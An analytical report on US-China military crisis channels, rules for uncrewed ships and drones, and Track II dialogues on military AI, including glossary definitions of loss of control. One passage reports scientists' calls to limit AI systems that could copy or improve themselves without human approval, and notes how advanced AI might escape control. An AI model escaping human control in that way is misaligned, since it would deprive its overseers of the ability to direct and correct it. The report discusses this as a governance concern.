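Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled calls between regional military commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. Chinese forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan at the time, so China stopped its regular talks on avoiding accidents just when an accident had become more likely. The announcement came from the foreign ministry, which suggests that political leaders made the decision and that Chinese naval officers had little say over whether their own safety talks went ahead.

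The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967 Washington used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken as hostile, according to *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in The Watch, a magazine of the US military's Northern Command. A successor to that line still connects the two capitals.

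The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but it works only if both sides agree to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. By contrast, Austin had spoken for an hour with the Russian defence minister in spring 2022, while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

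Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contact, and by the end of September 2024 all three kinds of exchange that China had cancelled had resumed. That month Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, and defence officials held policy talks in Beijing. The two militaries held their annual maritime meeting in November 2024 and more maritime talks in Shanghai in April 2025. The Watch reported in November 2025 that direct talks had not restarted, but its own list of meetings contradicts this. It also cites a more precise complaint from Politico, an American news outlet, that none of the talks had produced a reliable crisis link between senior leaders or between forces at sea and in the air.

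Former officials blame Beijing for this. Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, wrote in October 2025 that China had resisted "establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". That overstates China's resistance to written rules, since it had accepted both the 2014 code and the memoranda, but it is more accurate about communication in a crisis.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, discussed that problem in Malaysia at the end of October 2025. In early November Hegseth announced that the two had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems and would meet again to settle the details. Senior defence officials held the next round of policy talks in Washington on 15 and 16 December, according to The Star's *Senior US and Chinese defence officials meet as ‘military-to-military’ dialogue continues*. The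 talks are meant to be annual, but the previous round had taken place fifteen months earlier.

At the Trump-Xi summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds after the eight numbered results that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Almost a year after Hegseth's announcement, the two sides were still promising to write down how the channels would work.

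### What is running in practice

By late November 2026 the meetings had returned, but the crisis memorandum had not appeared.

| Arrangement | What it is for | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | Met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Signals and safe conduct for navies | Voluntary |
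| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014–15 | Rules of behaviour for American and Chinese crews | Officers review it every year at the maritime talks |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Discussion between senior defence officials | Held their 19th round in December 2025 |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Talks on how to communicate in an emergency | Held its fourth meeting on 2–3 November 2026 |
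| Memorandum on crisis communication and prevention | Agreed procedures for a crisis | Still under negotiation in mid-November 2026 |

The Shanghai meeting, from 18 to 20 November, resembled the old American-Soviet reviews. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that officers discussed the year's encounters, reviewed how each side had applied the rules and chose topics for 2027. But neither military has published its complaints or any change in behaviour that followed, so outsiders can't tell whether these reviews correct bad habits, as Lehman said the earlier ones did.

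The crisis working group has a weaker record. The Pentagon's account, published in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), calls the meetings annual, but the November session was only the fourth since the group began in October 2020. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon policy official, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office. They agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels. Neither commands ships or aircraft, and the talks were held at a much lower rank than the 1973 review, which two admirals led.

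The latest delay may be due more to Washington than to Beijing. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profile* (2026), citing Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, wrote that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum. The negotiators had hoped to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at a summit there with Trump and Vladimir Putin the same day. The three presidents' joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention encounters at sea or the memorandum. Global Times reviewed recent contacts between the US and Chinese militaries the next day and did not report a signing.

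## Do the rules for military encounters cover craft without crews?

The rules that American and Chinese officers reviewed in Shanghai mostly assume that someone is aboard to see a signal, answer the radio and fear a collision. Rivals seized an uncrewed craft in 2016, shot one down in 2019 and flew into one in 2023. Nobody died and no armed reprisals followed, but each time the two sides disagreed about which rule applied or whether anyone had broken it.

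### A glider and two drones

On 15 December 2016, the crew of the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, were about to recover two underwater gliders roughly 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders were slow, unarmed robots that measured the temperature and saltiness of the sea, which affect how far the sound of a submarine carries. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the *Bowditch* sent out a small boat and took one of the gliders. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed away with it.

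American officials then raised the matter with Beijing. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, meaning state property that no other state may seize. China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device, which it could hardly have done if American sailors had been aboard. The ministry said Chinese sailors had picked it up to protect passing ships, and China returned it five days later. The closest rule was in the 2014 memorandum on encounters. Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that under this text neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. But it was unclear whether a glider was a military vessel.

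On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two countries had no agreement on military encounters, so only general international law applied. A state controls the air above its land and its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Iran said the drone was inside that limit, and the United States said it was outside. With no diplomatic relations and no military hotline, they argued by publishing maps and coordinates and complaining to the United Nations.

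President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said they might have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but had chosen not to. Both sides evidently considered an attack on a machine less serious than an attack on people. Instead of striking, the United States imposed new sanctions, and American newspapers reported a cyber attack on Iranian military computers.

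On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters repeatedly harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, dumping fuel on it and flying in front of it. One then struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. According to Shugart, the fighters' conduct would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the MQ-9 had been a crewed aircraft. The agreement's definition of aircraft includes only "manned" ones, so it did not cover the drone.

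Washington and Moscow at least had ways to contact each other. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the next day the two defence ministers spoke by telephone, as did the two countries' most senior officers. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The US military then released the drone's video, which shows a fighter closing in and, after a break in the footage, a bent propeller. Russia's defence ministry gave the fighter pilots awards. The calls came too late to affect the encounter, and the officials had no agreed rule for judging it.

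Shugart thinks states may harass each other more when only machines are at risk, but may also find it easier to stop short of war, because losing a drone arouses less anger than losing a crew. The Iranian case fits both predictions, although Trump's late change of mind suggests that the United States came close to striking. The case also complicates any plan to give drones the same protection as crewed ships. A government that had promised to treat an attack on a drone like an attack on a crewed ship would find it harder to call off a strike.

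### When is a boat a military vessel?

The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the international collision regulations, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to Article 29 of the law of the sea convention and paragraph 1.3.3 of the code, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a workshop account by Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the workshop.

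CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* quotes Article 29, which defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries its national marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. An officer ashore might count as commanding an autonomous patrol boat, but on a plain reading a boat with no crew is not a warship.

Paragraph 1.3.3 leaves more room for craft without crews. A bilingual copy of the code, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), counts naval auxiliaries as naval ships, along with warships and submarines. It defines an auxiliary as any other vessel that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government work. The definition does not mention a crew, so a lawyer could argue that a crewless patrol boat is an auxiliary.

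The argument would then depend on whether the boat is a "vessel". Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that the law of the sea convention does not define a ship, while American law counts anything that people can use for transport on water as a vessel. A patrol boat meets that test more easily than a glider. Under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, uncrewed systems can be ships, but China need not agree. Founders Pledge and Shugart both say the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed vessels, but this is not certain.

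The code defines naval aircraft to include unmanned ones, but the 1972 agreement leaves them out. Underwater craft have the least protection, since that agreement covers even crewed submarines only when they are on the surface, according to a Department of the Navy (2008) instruction.

Even if both governments agreed that a crewless boat was a military vessel, several clauses would be hard to apply to it.

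| Subject | What the existing text covers | The difficulty with no crew |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and lasers (2014 memorandum) | Shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people | No guidance on blinding a boat's sensors or jamming its control link |
| Boarding and salvage (2014 memorandum) | Consent before one side boards or salvages the other's military craft | A stalled boat with nobody aboard is easy to mistake, or pretend to mistake, for wreckage |
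| Air encounters (2015 annex) | Avoiding collisions, and the conduct of aircrew | Ambiguous for one drone, with little guidance for two that meet |
| Radio calls (2014 code) | Voice calls on standard channels, in English | The boat may have no suitable radio and nobody to answer |
| Breakdowns (2014 code) | Whistle blasts, with two black balls by day or two red lights by night | The boat has to recognise that it has broken down |
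| Lookouts (collision regulations) | A constant watch from every vessel | The rules do not settle whether cameras or a distant operator can keep one |

The code covers some of what Shugart finds missing from the memorandum, so the gap is narrower than he suggests. The code advises commanders against using lasers in ways that damage another ship's equipment, which would include a camera. It also warns that interference with command and control systems may be a safety hazard. However, a ship that detects such interference is meant to identify the source and ask it to stop, which suits an accidental clash of frequencies better than deliberate jamming.

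Loose wording weakens the rules for crewed aircraft too. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes the air annex, under which pilots follow existing rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". The annex also discourages aircrew from using uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. A programmer cannot easily turn either provision into an instruction for a drone. The first is harder because somebody has to decide beforehand when the mission matters more than the rule.

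### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other forces. They might also tell each other about deployments to disputed areas, have their militaries consult on problems and set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement would probably have to be in writing but could be useful without being legally binding.

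Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the rules that European states developed for ships in wartime. Captains far from home had to act on their own judgement, so the rules settled in advance which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and how to keep captured crews safe. Autonomous craft will likewise spend time out of touch with their commanders. Other navies could check whether the craft followed rules about movement by watching them, without reading their software.

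The best rules would be ones each side has its own reasons to keep. An army has a reason to spare prisoners, for example, because killing them encourages its enemies to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state might declare that its armed autonomous craft will return fire but never shoot first. If every state did so and kept its word, no autonomous craft would start a battle.

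Waiting to be fired on is dangerous at sea, but a state can accept that risk more easily when the boat has no crew. It would still have to decide what counts as an attack. If jamming counts, the boat could fire on a destroyer that switched on its jammer to protect itself, even though the state had sincerely promised not to shoot first.

Submarines show how such rules can fail. Prize law required a submarine to surface before acting against a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack. In the First World War, the advantage of ignoring this rule was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. An agreement on autonomous craft could fail in the same way if obeying it made them much easier to destroy.

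Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, puts more weight on the aftermath of an accident, when governments need an established procedure for ending the confrontation. Kahn thinks the time is right because the technology is mature enough to use but still open to influence. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, also showed interest in a February 2020 article, which called for American-Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. The article was not an offer from his government.

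### The proposals of March 2024

Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to find out whether such an agreement was feasible, and a German donors' fund added $100,000. The resulting study, by Shugart in March 2024, covers all uncrewed craft, not only autonomous ones. Its proposals come in three stages so that Washington could begin without waiting for Beijing.

The United States would first declare that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 texts and the code to its own uncrewed craft. CNAS hopes that allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines would make similar declarations about the code. Next, American and Chinese officers would use their existing maritime talks to add uncrewed craft to the texts with a few small changes. Finally, the two governments would negotiate more ambitious measures:

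- radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones
- a rule against blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or disrupting its control links
- a way to announce that a craft is no longer under effective control
- types of area in which uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed
- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft

The procedure for the second stage would be simple. The two defence ministries can change or add annexes by mutual consent, which is how they added the air annex, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015).

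The weakest part of the package is its escape clause, which would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed. China and the United States would probably not sign without such a clause, but it means the rules could lapse in a crisis. An announced exemption would at least give the other side some warning.

### A crisis in 2030

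CNAS tested a draft of these ideas at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Current and former American officials, senior officers, AI experts and scholars spent part of the workshop criticising the draft. Some had recently taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts and described what they thought the Chinese government would accept. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone else had ever spent on it.

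Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, then ran a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a crisis as if they were making the decisions. The scenario was set in 2030, when China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands. The United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides had many uncrewed craft in the air and at sea. Each group of participants considered how the crisis might develop if the two countries had already adopted certain measures.

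Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to join or broke its word. But Shugart concludes from the exercise that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, because one or both sides might set them aside to use uncrewed craft for limited shows of force, as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation.

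These findings are compatible if the measures mainly prevent accidents in ordinary times. But the exercise is weak evidence for either finding. The participants had just spent hours discussing the measures they were asked to imagine in force, and Founders Pledge lists no Chinese officials among those present. A single discussion of an invented crisis can reveal flaws in a proposal but can't show how much the proposal would reduce the danger.

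Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by acting alone, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. He also expects a public declaration to pressure China, though he accepts that it might make Beijing more suspicious. A step that gives up so little is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, but it can still prevent collisions, even if other countries' craft behave recklessly.

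### Could a rival abuse the rules?

A rule for uncrewed craft has to work even when the other side lies, looks for weaknesses or wants a confrontation. The proposals differ a good deal on these points.

| Proposal | Room for deception | What it might reveal | Use against deliberate harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended memoranda | Limited, because other crews can see how a craft moves | How the craft reacts when another comes close | Gives the victim a rule to cite in a protest |
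| Standard signals and frequencies | A craft can broadcast a false position, though radar may expose it | The craft's location, and a frequency to jam | Lets a distant operator object during the encounter |
| Sign for loss of control | High, because an attacker can show it too | Which kinds of interference disable the craft | None, and a harasser may try to trigger it |
| Areas without armed craft | High for small craft and for explosives inside a hull | Which craft normally carry weapons | Makes an encounter less deadly but no less likely |
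| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | High, because outsiders can rarely check | Little, though it may conflict with US policy on discussing where its nuclear weapons are | None |

The sign for loss of control would have been the most useful to the destroyer captain at the reef, but it is also the easiest to abuse. In the earlier example, faults caused 100 sudden turns for every 10 caused by attacks, so a boat that turned had about a 9% chance of being an attacker. Suppose 90 of the 100 faulty boats and 2 of the 10 attackers show two red lights. A boat showing the lights then has only a 2% chance of being an attacker. The boats without lights include 10 faulty ones and 8 attackers, so their chance of being an attacker is 44%. The sign therefore protects boats that detect their own faults, but faulty boats that don't are in greater danger than before.

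If all ten attackers showed the lights, a boat showing them would have a 10% chance of being an attacker, and the captain would have learned almost nothing. The two navies could discourage this trick by agreeing that a boat with its lights on must stop its engine if it can, and that a warship may disable it if it keeps coming. An honest owner might accept that, since losing a boat is better than starting a war. But a rival could then jam a working boat until its lights came on, and after the seizure of the glider, the US Navy would have reason to worry about who would collect the boat.

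Predictable behaviour has a similar drawback, because a rival can exploit it. If American boats always turned away when another craft came within 500 metres, a Chinese captain could drive them off course at will. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it is programmed to respond. A published rule would reveal part of that programming without any provocation. Navies could reduce this risk by agreeing on safe distances and letting each side decide how its boats keep them.

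Areas without armed craft raise a political problem as well. Horowitz and Scharre noted in 2021 that the places most in need of restrictions are those that two states both claim, where keeping forces out can look like giving up the claim. Shugart therefore suggests agreeing beforehand only on types of area, and letting either or both militaries announce specific ones when tension rises. This avoids an argument in advance over which places to include, but it relies on commanders disarming their craft when they are most likely to want them armed.

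None of the proposals would do much to stop a pilot who means to interfere with a drone. CNAS concludes that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the MQ-9 collision, and the fact that Russian pilots had flown close to crewed American aircraft in the years before it supports that view. Extending the 1972 agreement to drones could still have helped afterwards, because American officers could have brought the video to a review meeting as evidence of a breach, as they once brought complaints about Soviet ships. That would have mattered only if Moscow wanted such flying to stop, and the pilots' awards suggest that it did not.

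### Since 2024

By early December 2026 neither government had announced that it would extend the 2014 memorandum or its air annex to uncrewed vessels. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler asked what would happen if autonomous drone ships from different countries collided. They wanted the two presidents to widen their governments' discussions of AI from nuclear to conventional weapons and have the revived military talks work out the details. They argued that exchanging views could help each side tell an accident from an intended use of a weapon, but they did not propose new wording for the memorandum.

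The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 might carry a report of such a collision, but the two navies would still lack a common rule for deciding which boat should have given way. Civilian ships also lack binding rules for autonomous operation. CNAS reported in 2024 that the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that oversees the collision regulations, expected voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. The organisation later moved its target for binding rules to 2032. The drone boat that the US Navy deployed in October 2026 went to sea before these rules were in place, and while the memorandum still left it unclear whether such a boat is a military vessel.

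## What have American and Chinese experts achieved by talking about military AI?

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss military AI. This Track II dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. In such a dialogue, experts can discuss questions such as whether a crewless boat is a military vessel without waiting for their governments to arrange a meeting. The participants have published parallel glossaries and several papers, and some of them think they helped to produce Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

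### How the dialogue works

The idea for the dialogue came from a session on AI at a conference that CISS hosted in July 2019. CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalls that Brookings proposed it after the session, in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name the dialogue's founders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and John Allen, a retired American officer.

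Both sides feared that AI could draw their countries into a war neither wanted. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, says people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race but had few ways to discuss it with each other. He also hoped that any norms the two leading AI powers worked out would spread to other countries, as some nuclear norms had.

Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later led the American delegation. The Chinese team included scholars of law, computing and international relations, and two retired senior colonels. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members and adds that a few important ones prefer not to be named.

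Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the work. The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Meserole thinks it helped that they had first met in person, since dinners and private conversations had built some trust.

The organisers published nothing for the first few years, but they kept their governments informed by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments. The presence of officials brings the dialogue close to Track 1.5, although the organisers call it Track II.

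The dialogue continued after official military talks broke off in August 2022. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, but they admit that progress was halting. Xiao says new sanctions made the meetings harder. The teams had held nine rounds by February 2024 and three more by February 2025, but held only two in the sixteen months after that.

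Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic. According to Meserole, the most useful memos covered how AI systems fail. If American officials think Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they may expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service and feel pressure to do the same. Meserole says the memos helped counter this argument. But they could show only what the experts knew, not whether either military acted on it.

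Jacquelyn Schneider, who later ran the Washington exercise on uncrewed craft, also designed crisis scenarios for the dialogue. She began with simple cases, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and wrote them so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Other scenarios covered autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders in battle.

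The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the scenarios showed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, recalls that almost everyone wanted to keep humans in control. But the players were experts with time to think, and officers in a real crisis might delegate more to machines.

### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they were using the same words in different ways. They were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and CISS reported that the two sides had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25.

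The two sides published separate glossaries. The American one, Brookings (2024), appeared on 30 August 2024, and its editors added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. The main Chinese one is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams met in Munich in February 2025 and exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) followed in December with the Chinese definition of "loss of control".

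| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to act lawfully, and have a tested weapon that they are trained to control | People confirm what the weapon does at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike |
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways people cannot predict |
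| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not do what people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

An operator who approves every strike after a glance at a screen would meet the Chinese definition of meaningful human control, because a person confirmed each one. The operator would not meet the American definition if they lacked enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful. An American officer might study the likely targets carefully and then send out an armed boat that chooses one an hour later. The American definition might allow this, but the Chinese definition requires someone to confirm the target before the strike. Both governments could therefore promise meaningful human control and still operate their boats very differently.

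The Chinese category of unacceptable weapons is narrow, because a weapon apparently must have all five features to be included. An armed boat that people could switch off would not be included, even if it chose its own targets. Acceptable weapons must let people intervene at any time, so an armed boat that loses its radio link might belong to neither category.

The definitions of loss of control could matter for an incident channel. Suppose a sensor fault turns the patrol boat at the reef towards the destroyer, but an operator ashore can still stop it. This is a loss of control by the Chinese definition, because the boat is not doing what its owner intended, but not by the American one, because someone can still direct the boat. If the two navies agreed to report every loss of control, Chinese officers might expect a call that American officers saw no reason to make. The Chinese entry also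 covers AI that helps terrorists to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would more likely call misuse.

Neither glossary binds a government. The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China. The American experts took their definition from an earlier paper by Horowitz and Scharre, while Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) says that the dialogue has not produced an agreed glossary and that Americans do not use the term "meaningful human control". The second claim is true of Pentagon policy, but the American experts do define the term.

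In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Brookings says the teams wanted to compare the terms their governments used instead of settling for the little on which both could agree. It never promised common definitions. Dong Ting of CISS adds that the discussions helped each side understand why the other defined a term as it did. This is useful to people drafting an agreement, but they would still have to choose one meaning for each term.

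### Papers on AI crises

In 2025 the participants published a set of papers on how military AI could cause a crisis, including the essay in which Xiao discusses the security dilemma. The opening paper, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, divides a crisis into four phases. At the reef, a sensor fault or an order to ram would be the initiation, the boat's turn the action, a collision the effect, and the destroyer's gunfire the response. If the response also relied on AI, a second failure could make the crisis worse.

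Sisson suggests three ways to decide which dangers to tackle first. Governments could multiply the probability of each danger by its seriousness, count the situations in which it might arise, or start with the technology closest to military use. Faulty patrol boats would rank high on the last two methods, because they are already at sea and could fail in many ways, but a false warning of a nuclear attack could come first if governments looked mainly at seriousness. Sisson admits that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao of CISS would start with technology that is nearly ready while watching for sudden advances elsewhere.

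Sun also criticises systems in which human control is only nominal. He writes that in many of them the person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. The Chinese glossary's definition has the same weakness.

Kahl's reply contains the most detailed proposals. They include exchanging test procedures without sharing code, giving notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms, and agreeing on a way to check that a voice or message on an official line is not an AI forgery. He also proposes that in routine encounters, such as one ship following another, no weapon should fire without a person's authorisation. The captain at the reef would then have less reason to fear an attack that no one had ordered. But Kahl concedes that outsiders can rarely tell whether a military platform uses AI, so the captain would have to trust the promise without being able to check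 it.

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai returned to the subject in September 2026 with Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might exceed its instructions, and the victim would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

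Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants the hotline because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A caller could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

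Jiang also asks for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The parallel glossaries had shown this problem two years earlier but did not solve it.

Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel. The channel resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, but Jiang's paper appeared only about two weeks before their summit, when the governments were already preparing talks on AI. Horowitz and Scharre had also proposed a hotline for autonomous incidents in 2021. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that Jiang's paper influenced the agreement.

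### Other unofficial channels

Another Track II process dealt more directly with engineering. After nearly two years of discussion, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a white paper on how militaries should test weapons that rely heavily on AI. They wanted to find out whether people from rival countries could agree on testing principles, and their joint paper is firmer evidence of agreement than two parallel glossaries.

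The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. The talks are mainly about advanced AI in general, and much less about how armed forces behave. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists called for limits on AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. They know more than most defence scholars about how advanced AI might escape control, but have less to offer on military questions such as how a destroyer captain should interpret another vessel's sudden turn.

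The Sanya Initiative has brought together retired American and Chinese generals and admirals since 2008, although it covers military relations in general. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun recommends that retired officers and scholars continue to discuss AI risks and decisions in a crisis. He suggests they could also work out which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

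Experts have agreed on a single text in some channels where the subject is less sensitive. A dialogue on the digital economy met for the eighth time in October 2025 and issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). CISS has also worked with Europeans. Its *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes four meetings on AI and international security that it held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

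### Did the experts influence Biden and Xi?

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) recounts. People often cite the case to argue for keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

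The experts had reached the same position before official AI talks began in spring 2024. Brookings reported at the time that both teams believed humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese organisers also sent reports to their government, so the idea could have reached officials that way, but none of the published documents shows that an official took it from the dialogue.

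Kahl said in January 2025 that the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on. That is accurate, and he did not claim that the experts caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further at the same event and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because Brookings had recorded the agreement months before either side published its glossary, and the glossaries had no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

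Official diplomacy is another possible cause of the statement. CNAS writes that Xi agreed to it "after a year of grinding diplomacy", and does not mention the experts in that account. Both explanations could be true, because diplomats can use an idea that experts have already discussed. But nothing in the official record requires the experts' involvement to explain it.

Each government also had its own reasons to accept the principle. The United States had adopted a similar policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Xi holds that post, so keeping AI out of the decision also protects his authority. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies human control led by the Communist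 Party as a defining principle of Chinese thinking about military AI.

China had also used similar language in public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American research institute, quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that the world must prevent risks "beyond human control" and "autonomous machine killing". He was not speaking specifically about nuclear weapons, but his statement was fairly close to the one in Lima.

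The experts may still have helped by showing American officials that Chinese specialists were willing to accept the principle, which would have made it a more promising subject for negotiation. Evangelista could test a similar claim about Soviet policy because he had access to Russian archives. To test this one for Lima, historians will need the drafts and internal memos from both governments, and they may never see the Chinese ones.

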